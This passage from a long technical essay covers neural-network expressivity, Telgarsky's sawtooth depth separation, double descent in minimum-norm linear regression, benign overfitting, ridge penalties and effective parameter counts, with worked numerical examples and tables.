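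Vardi and colleagues prove that this many bits is also enough, up to logarithmic factors, when each weight has at most about √n bits. Ordinary computer formats use 16 or 32 bits per weight. At 32 bits, a network needs at least 31,250 weights to store a million labels. By the rates in the table, extra depth therefore stops saving weights at about 32 layers. Trained language models store only a few bits per parameter, as a later section describes.

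The same trade-off appears in the VC dimension. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proved that the largest VC dimension of ReLU networks with p weights and L layers lies between constant multiples of pL log(p/L) and pL log p. It therefore grows roughly with the number of weights times the depth. Depth makes no difference if units output only 0 or 1, because such units cannot pass on the unread digits of a number, and the VC dimension is then of order p log p.

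Their proof stores the labels in a table. With 10,000 rows and 100 columns, the network stores each row as a single 100-bit weight. Each input specifies a row and a column, the first layer selects the weight for that row, and the later layers extract the digit for that column. By their formula, 13,202 parameters in 503 layers can produce every labelling of these million inputs. They also find that weights near the input add more to the VC dimension than weights near the output, which is consistent with this construction because more layers follow them to extract their digits.

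A VC dimension of n requires a network to fit every labelling of only one set of n points, while the constructions of Vardi and of Yang must work for every well-separated set. Vardi and colleagues were surprised that this harder task needs only slightly more weights. The VC bound also shows that their networks are close to the smallest possible. It requires p times L to be at least about n, and because a network cannot have more layers than weights, p cannot fall much below √n even with unlimited precision.

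### Telgarsky's sawtooth

For some regular patterns, depth saves far more. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, used the tent map, which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. On this interval, two ReLU units compute it:

tent(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½)

As Zhao points out, the output also lies between 0 and 1, so it can be fed into another copy. The first tent's output rises from 0 to 1 as x moves from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as x moves from ½ to 1, and the second copy produces a complete tooth during each half. Each further copy doubles the number of teeth. Each tooth has two straight pieces, so ten tents in sequence produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pieces.

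Drawing this sawtooth takes 20 hidden units in ten layers of two, with 61 weights and offsets in total. In a network with one input and one hidden layer, each unit adds at most one bend, so W units give at most W + 1 pieces. Such a network therefore needs at least 1,023 units to draw the sawtooth's 1,024 pieces. In general, adding two functions at most adds their numbers of pieces, while applying one to the output of the other can multiply them.

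Telgarsky used this to derive a lower bound on errors. The ten-tent network correctly labels 1,024 evenly spaced points whose labels alternate between 0 and 1. A function with t straight pieces can cross the level ½ fewer than 2t times, and he showed that it must mislabel at least a fraction (n − 4t)/(3n) of n such points. A network with one hidden layer of 127 units has at most 128 pieces, so it mislabels at least a sixth of the 1,024 points for any setting of its weights.

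Telgarsky (2016) proved a more general theorem, for networks of any input dimension, in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*. For every whole number k, there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units that no network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ units can approximate closely. For k = 20, the deep network has 16,008 layers and 24,012 units, while a network with at most 20 layers would need more than a million units to approximate it closely. The survey *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) compares this to results on logic circuits, where imitating a deep circuit with a shallow one can also require exponentially many gates.

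The sawtooth is consistent with the counting argument because it produces only one of the 2^1,024 possible labellings, and a very regular one. Telgarsky also proved that when there are enough points relative to a network's weights and layers, the network mislabels at least a quarter of them on nearly every random labelling. Depth can reduce the required network size exponentially only when the target has a repeating structure that the layers can reuse.

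They also require steep functions. The slope of the sawtooth doubles with every tent and reaches 1,024 after ten. Telgarsky noted that an analysis based on slope could therefore erase the benefit of depth. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (Nakhleh and Nowak, 2026) proves a result of this kind. It measures a network by the size of its weights and allows any number of units. In each hidden layer after the first, the absolute values of a unit's incoming weights may sum to at most 1, and the remaining scale goes into the output weights. The tent's weights of 2 and −4 have absolute values that sum to 6, and the excess compounds from layer to layer.

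Under this measure, adding any number of layers enlarges the set of functions of one input by at most a constant factor. With more inputs, the functions still cannot oscillate rapidly in any direction. Whether the sawtooth is simple therefore depends on if simplicity is measured by the number of units or the size of the weights.

### One parameter, and a network of fixed size

The curves sin(θx), which the previous section mentioned for their infinite VC dimension, have a single parameter θ. This one number can encode any list of labels for the inputs 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, if we predict "plus" where the sine is positive and "minus" where it is negative. We write the labels as the digits of a binary fraction, with 0 for plus and 1 for minus, add a final 1, and set θ to 2π times that fraction. Each doubling of x moves the digits one place to the left, and whole turns don't affect the sine,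 so the first digit after the point decides the sign. For the labels plus, minus, minus, the fraction is 0.0111 in binary, or 0.4375 in decimal, and the sine is 0.38 at x = 1, −0.71 at x = 2 and −1 at x = 4.

A million labels would need about a million digits in θ, so one number would hold the same information as before. The method also works only for some sets of inputs. For example, no value of θ gives the labels plus, plus, minus, plus at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4. An infinite VC dimension guarantees only that, for each size, there is some set of inputs that the class can label in all possible ways.

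Neural networks can show the same behaviour. In *Optimal Tradeoffs Between Network Size and Parameter Magnitude in Neural Approximation*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed an activation function that combines a triangular wave with an exponential curve. A network of fixed size that uses this activation can approximate any function in a broad class as closely as desired if its weights can have enough digits. The class includes every function on the unit cube whose values lie between −1 and 1 and differ by no more than the distance between the inputs. For functions of one variable, 35 non-zero parameters in six hidden layers are enough.

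For such functions, at a fixed depth and with B bits per weight, the best guaranteed average error is proportional to

(W²B)^(−1/d)

A layer contains roughly W²B bits in total, so a network can use wider layers in place of more precise weights, or the reverse. At fixed width, halving the error takes twice as many bits with one input (d = 1) and 1,024 times as many with ten inputs (d = 10).

ReLU networks cannot do this. A ReLU network of fixed size can produce only a limited number of straight pieces, whatever its weights, so some error remains even with unlimited precision. Sigmoid and tanh networks have a similar limit on how often they can oscillate. How much the parameter count limits expressivity therefore depends on the activation function and the number of digits, and with the activation function described above, the count alone sets no limit.

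### What typical networks represent

These constructions describe the most an architecture can do with carefully chosen weights. A trained model may compute a much simpler function, as the survey *Model Complexity of Deep Learning* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2021) explains.

The sawtooth shows that changing a network's weights can reduce its number of straight pieces far below the maximum. Halving both output weights of every tent lowers each tent's peak from 1 to ½. The second copy then receives only inputs between 0 and ½, which it returns unchanged, as does every later copy. The network still has 20 units in ten layers, but its function has two straight pieces instead of 1,024.

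Hanin and Rolnick's *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) counts the activation regions of networks with random initial weights. An activation region is a part of the input space in which no unit switches on or off, so the network is linear there. The maximum number of regions grows exponentially with depth, but the paper proves a far lower upper bound on the average number, which depends on the total number of units and the input dimension rather than on depth. Their companion paper, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), finds that the average number of regions along a line through the input space grows only in proportion to the number of units. For a network of 20 units, that suggests tens of regions along the line. Their theory also suggests that the numbers stay low during training, though the proof for initial weights doesn't guarantee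 it.

A wide network may also compute a function that a narrow one could compute almost as well. Wang, Wang and Ziyin (2026), in *Width-Independent Compressibility of Deep Neural Networks*, prove this for networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh and GELU. They treat a layer's output as a function of the original input and match its derivatives at one point up to order k. This requires no more units than the number of derivatives matched, and the remaining error shrinks geometrically as k grows. With two inputs and k = 10, there are 66 derivatives, so 66 of the layer's units are enough, whether it had 1,000 or 100,000. The compressed network has the same depth as the original.

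The number of derivatives rises steeply with the number of inputs. For a 784-pixel image, there are already 308,505 derivatives to match up to order 2, so the theorem is useful only when the data have few effective dimensions. The order k needed for a given accuracy also depends on the size of the network's weights, and the proof does not cover ReLU. The theorem is still consistent with the low region counts. In both cases, the number of units is a poor guide to the complexity of the function they compute.

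### From expressivity to test error

Too little expressivity puts a lower limit on error that no training can remove, as the alternating labels showed for a function with 128 pieces. Limited expressivity can also help, because a good fit is then evidence of a real pattern. Li and colleagues calculate the balance for the functions described above, when the n training labels are noisy and training comes very close to the lowest possible training error. At a suitable fixed depth, the expected squared distance from the true function is at most a constant times

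(W²B)^(−2/d) + W²B/n

As the network becomes more expressive, the first term falls and the second rises, because the network can fit more noise. For one input and a million samples, the terms are equal when W²B is 100, and both are then 0.0001. Apart from constants, a network ten units wide with one bit per weight would have the same guarantee as one five units wide with four bits per weight, but the theorem requires at least two bits. The bound follows the classical U-shaped curve, with bits in place of parameters. Like the classical account, it is an upper bound that becomes uninformative when W²B exceeds n.

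The random-label experiments showed that a model's expressivity no longer determines its test error once the model can memorise arbitrary labels. The three-point network fitted its labels exactly with either set of thresholds, but for an input of 2.5 it output −2 with one set and 0.5 with the other.

Even when a network can represent a solution, training may not find it. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) examines a task called sparse parity. Each input is a list of D numbers, all 1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. Someone who knows which k numbers matter can build a network with a width of order k, however long the list is. A learner that has to discover them from noisy gradients needs a much greater variety of hidden units. If the gradient noise stays at a fixed level, the required variety grows roughly as D^(k−1).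 For D = 100 and k = 3, this is of order 10,000, whereas representing the answer takes only a handful of units.

More precise gradients, which can come from more samples, reduce the width needed. The result applies to learners whose first layer does not change when the gradient feedback is zero, and it measures the variety of the hidden units, not their number. It gives one reason extra width could help during training even if a much smaller network could represent the final function.

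The memorisation theorems have the same limitation. Vardi and colleagues note that a network might reach its interpolation threshold with far fewer than n parameters, but they leave open whether ordinary training can find these compact fits. Belkin and colleagues found no sign of such fits in their test on handwritten digits.

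## Linear regression with more features than samples

Linear regression has no hidden layers to train, so its fitted weights have an explicit formula and their prediction error can be calculated. The model is a weighted sum of the p features in x. The n training labels follow y = x·β + ε, where β is the list of true weights and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². If p is greater than n, gradient descent started at zero finds the minimum-norm solution among the many exact fits. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) explains that every step adds a combination of the training inputs to the weights, so the weights stay within the n directions those inputs span, which contain only one exact fit, the minimum-norm one.

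### Why the error peaks when p equals n

Let X be the table of training inputs, with n rows and p columns. The fitted weights are X⁺y, where X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X, which is the ordinary inverse when X has one. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, splits them into two parts:

fitted weights = X⁺Xβ + X⁺ε

The first part is the portion of the true signal that lies in the directions the samples span. The second part comes from the noise. The singular values of X measure how strongly X stretches each direction. X⁺ reverses the stretching, so it divides the noise in each direction by that direction's singular value. If a singular value is close to zero, a small error in the labels becomes a large error in the weights.

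Two samples are enough to show this. Suppose both true weights are 1 and the inputs are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), so the correct labels are 1 and 1.1. If noise raises the second label to 1.2, the labels differ by 0.2 while the second feature differs by only 0.1, so the exact fit gives that feature a weight of 2. A label error of 0.1 has caused a weight error of 1. Adding a third feature, with a true weight of zero and values of 0 in the first sample and 1 in the second, makes the samples differ more, so the same noise moves the minimum-norm weights by only about 0.1. However, the fit now attributes most of the label difference to the third feature, and the second feature's weight drops to 0.02, far below its true value of 1.

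Random data come close to this degenerate case when p is close to n. Suppose p is 100 and 99 samples already span 99 directions. If each feature has variance 1, the next sample has a squared length of about 100, but on average the one remaining direction contributes only 1 to that total. The fit has to use this small component to match the part of the new sample's target value that the other directions don't explain, including noise. When there are far fewer samples than features, each new sample lies mostly in new directions, and when there are far more samples than features, the noise averages out. For such data, the smallest singular value is roughly the difference between √n and √p. With n = 100, it is about 2.9 at p = 50, close to zero at p = 100 and 4.1 at p = 200.

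### The error at each model size

Hastie and colleagues calculate the error for isotropic features, which are uncorrelated and all have the same variance, here 1. Let r² be the sum of the squared true weights, which measures the strength of the signal. The excess error is the expected squared difference between the model's prediction and the true rule's, so it leaves out the noise in the test labels. As n and p grow together at a fixed ratio γ = p/n, the excess error of the minimum-norm fit settles at

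- σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ below 1
- r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ above 1

These agree with Li and Goldenfeld's formulas for gradient descent if the starting weights are zero and σ² is subtracted.

Below the threshold, all the excess error comes from noise. Above it, the fitted weights lie in n of the p possible directions, so on average they capture a share n/p of the squared signal and lose the rest, which gives the term r²(1 − 1/γ). The noise term falls as γ grows because more features share the work of fitting the noise, and each needs a smaller weight. (Hastie and colleagues call the lost signal bias, because they hold the training inputs fixed. Nakkiran also averages over the inputs and therefore counts part of it as variance.)

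With n = 100, σ² = 1 and r² = 5, the formulas give:

| p | γ | Lost signal | Noise | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 90 | 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 110 | 1.1 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.5 |
| 200 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.6 |

Always predicting zero gives an excess error of 5. The fitted model's error is higher than that from 84 to 124 features. In the second descent, the error falls to about 3.5 near 181 features, then climbs back towards 5 as the weights shrink to zero. Every model with 77 features or fewer has a lower error than the best over-parameterised model. If the signal is no stronger than the noise, every over-parameterised fit is worse than predicting zero.

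The comparison favours small models because each row describes a different problem. The labels depend on 50 features at p = 50 and on 1,000 at p = 1,000, with the same total signal. Even the smallest model therefore has every relevant feature, and a larger p only adds weights to estimate.

Hastie and colleagues prove that the formulas also hold for random-feature models, whose features are not independent, provided that the non-linear activation is suitable and the signal has no preferred direction.

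### Adding samples can raise the error

The same formulas describe what happens when the model stays the same and the data set grows. With p = 100 and the same noise and signal:

| n | Excess error |
|---|---|
| 20 | 4.25 |
| 55 | 3.5 |
| 80 | 5.0 |
| 90 | 9.5 |
| 110 | 10.0 |
| 129 | 3.4 |
| 200 | 1.0 |

Going from 55 samples to 90 nearly triples the error, and it takes 129 samples to bring the error back down to its level at 55. Each additional sample lowers the error by 0.05 by recovering one more direction of the signal, but it also raises the noise term, σ²n/(p − n). Near the threshold, this increase is much larger than the 0.05 reduction.

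Nakkiran simulated the effect with 1,000 features, a noise variance of 0.01 and a signal strength of 1, and the average over 50 trials closely matched the formulas. With so little noise, the error falls until about 900 samples, then rises back to 1, the error of always predicting zero, by 990. *Deep Double Descent* reported that more data can also hurt translation models. *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (2020) derives how the error of a single fit varies around its limit. Under certain assumptions, the resulting confidence intervals confirm that the rise is not due to chance.

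The peak also appears in measured data. In *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026) reconstructed weekly maps of sea-surface temperature, each with 44,219 values, from at most 200 sensors. They described each map as a weighted sum of 100 fixed patterns and fitted the weights to the sensor readings, so the patterns are the features and the readings are the samples. Without a penalty, the error usually spiked at around 100 sensors, but at fewer in some set-ups. They explain that the nearly singular matrix amplifies anything the 100 patterns leave out, such as sensor noise or fine detail in the temperatures. When they removed both the noise and the fine detail, 100 or more sensors reconstructed the maps exactly. Using as many sensors as patterns is common in their field, but they identify it as the worst possible choice. One of their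 remedies is to use fewer sensors together with a penalty.

### What makes a large model win

A large model can have lower error on new data than a small one if the small one lacks features that carry part of the signal. Hastie and colleagues model this by letting the labels depend on many independent features, but the regression uses only p of them. The missing features act as extra label noise, so adding features both captures more signal and reduces this noise.

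Suppose that the included features carry a share γ/(1 + γ) of the signal, which is half of it at p = n. With n, σ² and r² as before, the excess error is 7.7 at p = 50, 6.0 at p = 200, 4.6 at p = 500 and 4.7 at p = 1,000. Predicting zero gives an excess error of 5, and no under-parameterised model does better. The error is lowest at around 530 features, where it is only slightly below 5. The gain is larger if new features capture the missing signal faster.

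*Double Descent* (2024) attributes the second descent to larger models approximating the true function better, and concludes that double descent "is really about under fitting, rather than over fitting". This explanation fits well when the small models lack some of the relevant features, but it doesn't fit the isotropic example, where they have all of them. In that example, the error still falls after the peak, but only because the noise term shrinks.

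A large model's advantage also depends on how people choose its features. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (2019) contrasts random selection with "prescient" selection, which takes the most useful features first. Random selection reasonably describes much of machine learning, where there are many features and each is weak, while a scientist often knows which measurements matter. If someone could pick 50 features that carried the entire signal, the excess error in the example would be 1.

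A large model can also have lower error than a small one when its features measure the same few things. In another model from Hastie and colleagues, the labels depend on a small number of hidden quantities, and each feature is a noisy mixture of them. Adding features repeats the measurements, so the noise averages out. In their calculations, the error falls steadily as γ grows beyond 1 and is lowest in the limit of infinitely many features. With 20 hidden quantities and 1,000 features, the covariance of the features, which records how they vary together, has 20 strong directions and many weak ones. The variance is 51 along each strong direction and 1 along each of the others, and the best weights lie entirely in the strong directions.

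### Benign overfitting and effective ranks

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out which covariances allow a model to fit noisy labels exactly and still predict almost as well as the true rule. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variances along the principal directions of the data, from largest to smallest. They define two effective ranks for the directions that remain after the k strongest:

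r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ_{k+1}² + λ_{k+2}² + …)

If the remaining directions all have the same variance, both ranks equal the number of those directions. If a few dominate, both are much smaller. (The rank r_k has nothing to do with the signal strength r².) Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where b is a constant greater than 1. It marks where the strong directions end and the weak ones begin. With the largest variance scaled to 1, the covariance is benign if three ratios go to zero as n grows:

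r₀/n → 0,  k*/n → 0,  n/R_{k*} → 0

A small r₀/n means the total variance is small compared with the number of samples, which keeps the fit from losing the signal. A small k*/n means there are few strong directions, so the samples determine their weights well. A small n/R_{k*} means there are far more weak directions than samples, enough to spread the noise thinly. When k* is well below n, the noise contributes at least a constant times σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*}) to the expected error, and a matching upper bound holds with high probability. The last two conditions are therefore necessary and sufficient for the noise to contribute little error.

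For example, take n = 100 and σ² = 1, with five strong directions of variance 1 and 10,000 weak ones of variance 0.001. The true weights are 1 in each strong direction and 0 elsewhere, so r² is again 5. The variances sum to 15, so r₀ = 15 and r₀/n = 0.15. With b = 2, the cut-off bn is 200. Removing k < 5 directions leaves r_k at most 15, but removing all five strong ones gives r₅ = R₅ = 10,000. So k* = 5, k*/n = 0.05 and n/R_{k*} = 0.01.

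For these numbers, Hastie and colleagues' formula for general covariances gives an excess error of about 0.10. Ordinary regression on the five strong features alone gives about 0.05, and predicting zero gives 5. Using 10,005 features and fitting every noisy label exactly therefore adds only about 0.05 to the excess error of the five-feature regression.

The label noise adds little error on new inputs because each training sample has its own random pattern across the 10,000 weak directions, almost unrelated to any other sample's. The regression uses these patterns to fit the noise in each label. A new input has a different pattern, so the fitted noise mostly cancels in its prediction.

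The variance in the weak directions matters as much as their number. Only that variance differs between the rows of the table, so the model has 10,005 parameters in every row.

| Variance of each weak direction | r₀/n | k*/n + n/R_{k*} | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.001 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.01 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.01 | 5.0 |

In the last two rows, the weak directions absorb the noise even better, but they also absorb the signal, because the model can fit the labels almost entirely without the strong features. The last row is the isotropic case.

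*An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) uses a looser standard, comparing the exact fit with the best-tuned ridge regression on the same features. By that standard, overfitting is nearly harmless whenever R_k is large relative to n for some small k, whether or not the tuned model can learn the target. The last row of the table meets this condition. The exact fit there does almost no worse than the best-tuned ridge regression, which also has an error of 5.0 because it learns almost nothing about the target.

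How often real data meet Bartlett and colleagues' conditions is less clear. If the data have infinitely many dimensions and a fixed covariance, the variances have to decay at almost exactly one rate. Among sequences of the form 1/(k^α ln^β(k + 1)), only those with α = 1 and β greater than 1 are benign. The conditions are much easier to meet if the dimension is finite but grows faster than n. The large variances can then decay very quickly, provided every direction also has a small amount of extra variance and the sum of this extra variance is small compared with n, but not exponentially small. Bartlett and colleagues regard the finite-dimensional case as more typical.

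The result also assumes that the true rule is linear in the features. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) proves that if it is not, the minimum-norm fit generally stays worse than the best linear predictor by a fixed amount, even with an ideal covariance. The missing features in Hastie and colleagues' model do not cause this problem because they are independent of the included ones and so act like ordinary noise. The theorem also does not carry over directly to neural networks. Very wide networks can behave almost like linear models in their parameters, but Bartlett and colleagues point out that the features of those linear models violate one of the theorem's independence assumptions. According to *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025), the theory is far less developed outside linear regression, even for linear classifiers.

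### Positive, zero and negative ridge penalties

Ridge regression minimises the sum of squared training errors plus λ times the sum of squared weights. In a direction with singular value s, it multiplies the noise by s/(s² + λ), compared with 1/s without the penalty. With λ = 20 and s = 0.1, the factor falls from 10 to 0.005, which removes the amplification that causes the peak. With s = 10, it falls only from 0.1 to 0.083. The penalty also multiplies the signal in each direction by s²/(s² + λ), which is less than 1, so too large a penalty increases the error.

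For isotropic features, the best penalty is pσ²/r², as Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, show for Gaussian inputs. It doesn't depend on the number of samples. With n = 100, σ² = 1 and r² = 5, Hastie and colleagues' formulas give:

| p | Best penalty | Excess error without penalty | Excess error with best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 1 | 0.74 |
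| 90 | 18 | 9 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 20 | infinite | 1.8 |
| 110 | 22 | 10.5 | 2.0 |
| 200 | 40 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

The peak disappears, and additional samples no longer raise the error. With p fixed at 100 and a penalty of 20, the error falls from 2.9 at n = 55 to 2.0 at n = 90 and 1.6 at n = 110. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that for isotropic Gaussian inputs, more samples never raise the expected error of optimally tuned ridge regression, for any n, p and true weights. This is because an extra sample cannot make any singular value smaller, and with the best penalty, the error falls as any singular value grows. They also constructed an example, with non-Gaussian inputs and noise that varies from input to input, in which even the tuned error rises with more samples.

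Whether a tuned model should be large depends on what the additional features contain. Nakkiran and colleagues also considered a fixed problem in which a model of size p uses p random combinations of a larger set of inputs. With the best penalty, larger models are never worse. In the table, by contrast, each row is a different problem, and the error rises with p. Hastie and colleagues found that when later features carried less and less of the missing signal, the tuned error was lowest at around γ = 1, where the error without a penalty is highest.

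In practice nobody knows σ² or r², but Hastie and colleagues prove that, for isotropic features, choosing the penalty by leave-one-out cross-validation does as well in the limit as knowing them would. For each of several penalties, this method predicts each training label from a model fitted to the other samples. It then selects the penalty with the lowest error.

With isotropic features and noisy labels, the best penalty is always positive. With a few strong directions and many weak ones, it can be zero or negative, because the weak features already act as a penalty on the strong ones. The strength of this built-in penalty is the sum of the weak features' variances, which is 10 in the example with 10,000 weak directions of variance 0.001. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) finds the best additional penalty by subtracting the built-in penalty from the usual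 optimum. For the five strong features, the usual optimum is 5 × 1/5 = 1, so the best additional penalty is 1 − 10 = −9. The exact fit shrinks the strong weights too much, and a negative penalty partly reverses this.

The value of −9 applies in the limit of very many, very weak features. With only 10,000 features, a negative penalty also makes the fit store more noise in the weak directions. Solving the equations for this case gives a best penalty of about −3, which lowers the excess error only from 0.10 to 0.09. The ridge formula remains usable as long as the magnitude of a negative penalty is smaller than the square of the smallest singular value, which is about 8 in this example.

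*Benign overfitting in ridge regression* (2020) similarly concludes that a negative penalty can help for covariances in which the variances drop sharply and then level off, if the signal is strong enough relative to the noise. In Hastie and colleagues' model with hidden quantities, the best penalty at large γ is zero, even with noisy labels. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) cites experiments on real data in which a negative penalty was best, and *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (2020) shows two-layer networks that do better with a zero or negative penalty.

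The best penalty also depends on which directions carry the signal. *Optimal ridge regularization revisited* (Timmermans and Alvarez, 2026) derives an equation for the best penalty when the test inputs are the same as the training inputs and only the label noise is new. When the noise is low, this penalty is smaller if the true weights lie along directions in which the data vary little, because a penalty shrinks the weights most in those directions. It is always positive if there is any noise. A negative penalty can help only on new inputs, where it can reverse excessive shrinkage. On the training inputs there is no such shrinkage, because an exact fit reproduces the training labels in full.

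## Counting effective parameters in trees, regressions and networks

The linear models with five strong and 10,000 weak directions all had 10,005 weights, but their excess errors ranged from 0.06 to 5.0, so the number of weights cannot explain the difference. Researchers have proposed several other measures of complexity, and double descent disappears when they plot test error against some of them. People therefore disagree about whether the second descent is a property of large models or an artefact of the measure chosen for the horizontal axis.

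### Two ways of adding parameters

Belkin and colleagues reported double descent in neural networks, decision trees, boosted trees and linear regression. In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) repeated the three experiments without neural networks, using 10,000 images of handwritten digits. They found that in each one, the error peaks exactly where the experiment switches from one way of adding parameters to another.

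A decision tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain pixel is dark, to sort inputs into groups called leaves. Its prediction for an input is the average label of the training examples in the same leaf. Each leaf holds one fitted number, so the leaves are the parameters. A tree cannot have more leaves than training examples, and it usually stops growing earlier because a leaf whose examples all share one label needs no further splitting. Belkin and colleagues grew a single tree to its maximum size, then added parameters by averaging the predictions of more and more full-grown trees. The trees differ because each considers a random selection of pixels at every split. Belkin and colleagues plotted the total number of leaves on the horizontal axis throughout.

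Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves per tree and the number of trees separately. With the number of trees fixed, adding leaves made the test error fall and then either rise or level off. Adding trees of a fixed size only lowered the error. The double descent curve appears when someone adds leaves until the trees reach their maximum size and then adds trees. Switching from leaves to trees at a different tree size moved the peak, and switching early enough removed it. One tree with 2,000 leaves and twenty trees with 100 leaves each have the same parameter count, but they lie at different points on both the leaf curve and the tree curve.

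Boosting fits small trees in sequence, each to the errors left by the previous ones. In the original experiment, every tree had ten leaves. Belkin and colleagues added trees until the training error was almost zero, then averaged several independently boosted models. Here too, the test error peaked only at the switch from adding trees to averaging models.

### Minimum-norm regression as a fit to n components

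The only way to add parameters to a linear regression seems to be to add features. Belkin and colleagues used random Fourier features, each of which is the cosine of a random weighted sum of the pixels. When the number of features p exceeded the number of samples n, they took the minimum-norm solution.

Curth and colleagues prove that this solution makes the same predictions as a procedure with two steps:

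1. Ignore the labels, find the n directions that the training inputs span in feature space, and describe every input by its n coordinates along those directions.
2. Fit ordinary least squares to the n coordinates.

The two agree because the minimum-norm weights already lie within those n directions, which contain only one exact fit. With 100 samples and 1,000 features, the regression fits only 100 numbers. With 2,000 features it would still fit 100, but along different directions.

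Weak directions amplify noise, and more features help by strengthening the weakest of the n directions. For the isotropic features of the last section, with n = 100, the largest singular value is about 42 times the smallest at p = 110, six times at p = 200 and twice at p = 1,000. Curth and colleagues measured a similar improvement in the Fourier features.

Regression therefore also has two settings, the number of directions fitted and the number of surplus features that only improve those directions. Each new feature adds a direction to fit until p = n, after which new features are surplus. Principal component regression fits only the strongest few directions, so Curth and colleagues could use it to vary the two settings separately. Test error followed a U-shaped curve as the number of directions grew, but only fell as surplus features were added. They moved or removed the peak in test error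 by stopping at fewer than n directions and then adding features. They produced several peaks, some at p greater than n, by alternating between adding directions and adding surplus features. Some of the models with a second descent never reached zero training error, so interpolation cannot be the cause of that descent.

This explains the peak but does not remove it. The researchers chose when to start averaging in the tree experiment, whereas in minimum-norm regression the change happens at p = n because the data run out of new directions there. A map of sea-surface temperatures reconstructed from 100 sensors and 100 patterns will be bad whichever way the parameters are counted.

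### Counting through the training labels

All three methods predict with a weighted sum of the training labels:

prediction at x = s₁(x)y₁ + s₂(x)y₂ + … + sₙ(x)yₙ

Statisticians call such methods smoothers. Curth and colleagues define the effective number of parameters on m test inputs as n/m times the sum of all the squared weights:

effective parameters = (n/m) Σⱼ Σᵢ sᵢ(xⱼ)²

The nearest-neighbour method averages the labels of the k closest training examples. With n = 100 training examples and k = 5, each of the five labels has a weight of 1/5, so the squared weights add up to 5 × 1/25 = 1/5 for every test input, and the effective number of parameters is 100 × 1/5 = 20. The effective number is 100 when k = 1 and 1 when k = 100.

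The formula squares the weights because, if each label has independent noise of variance σ², the noise in a prediction has variance σ² times the sum of the squared weights. For ordinary regression with p below n, the formula gives exactly p on the training inputs, which is why statisticians treat it as a count of parameters.

It also shows why averaging trees helps. Suppose each of 10,000 training examples has its own leaf. One tree then copies a single label, and its effective number of parameters is 10,000. If twenty trees copy twenty different labels for the same test input, each label has a weight of 1/20. The effective number then falls to 500, while the number of leaves grows from 10,000 to 200,000.

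The older statistical measure used only the training inputs. Curth and colleagues' main change was to allow any inputs, and past the threshold this makes a large difference. A regression that fits every label exactly gives each training input's own label a weight of 1 and all the others 0, so its effective number there is always n. On new inputs it can be much higher or lower. For isotropic features, it equals n/σ² times the noise part of the excess error, so the earlier example with n = 100, σ² = 1 and r² = 5 gives:

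| p | Effective number, training inputs | Effective number, new inputs | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| 90 | 90 | 900 | 9 |
| 110 | 100 | 1,000 | 10.5 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 11 | 4.6 |

In all three experiments with digits, the effective number of parameters on new inputs stopped rising at the switch. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against this number, the second descent folded back over the first part of the curve and formed U shapes.

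The table shows that the effective number predicts excess error among models above the threshold, but not between models on opposite sides of it. Let e be the effective number on new inputs divided by n. Above the threshold, the excess error is r²/(1 + e) + σ²e, which is U-shaped in e, with a minimum of about 3.5 at 124 effective parameters. But the models with 50 and 200 features both have 100 effective parameters, and the larger has 3.5 times the error of the smaller. The larger model loses some of the signal, and the effective number leaves out that loss because it measures only sensitivity to noise.

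The difference between training and new inputs may also help explain why statisticians did not describe double descent earlier. Much of the classical theory concerns error on new labels at the training inputs. A model that fits the training data exactly predicts the old label at each of those inputs, so its expected squared error is 2σ² whatever the model's size, and a second descent is impossible.

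The calculation needs test inputs but no test labels, so it could help people choose between models before testing them. Curth and colleagues tried this with boosted models that had different tree sizes and learning rates but all fitted the training data almost exactly. Models with fewer effective parameters tended to have lower test error. Curth and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal, and choosing the model with the fewest effective parameters can fail. In the regression problem where small models lack some of the relevant features, the best over-parameterised model had about 530 features and 23 effective parameters. As more features are added, the effective number falls towards zero and the error rises back to that of always predicting zero.

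### Following a network through training

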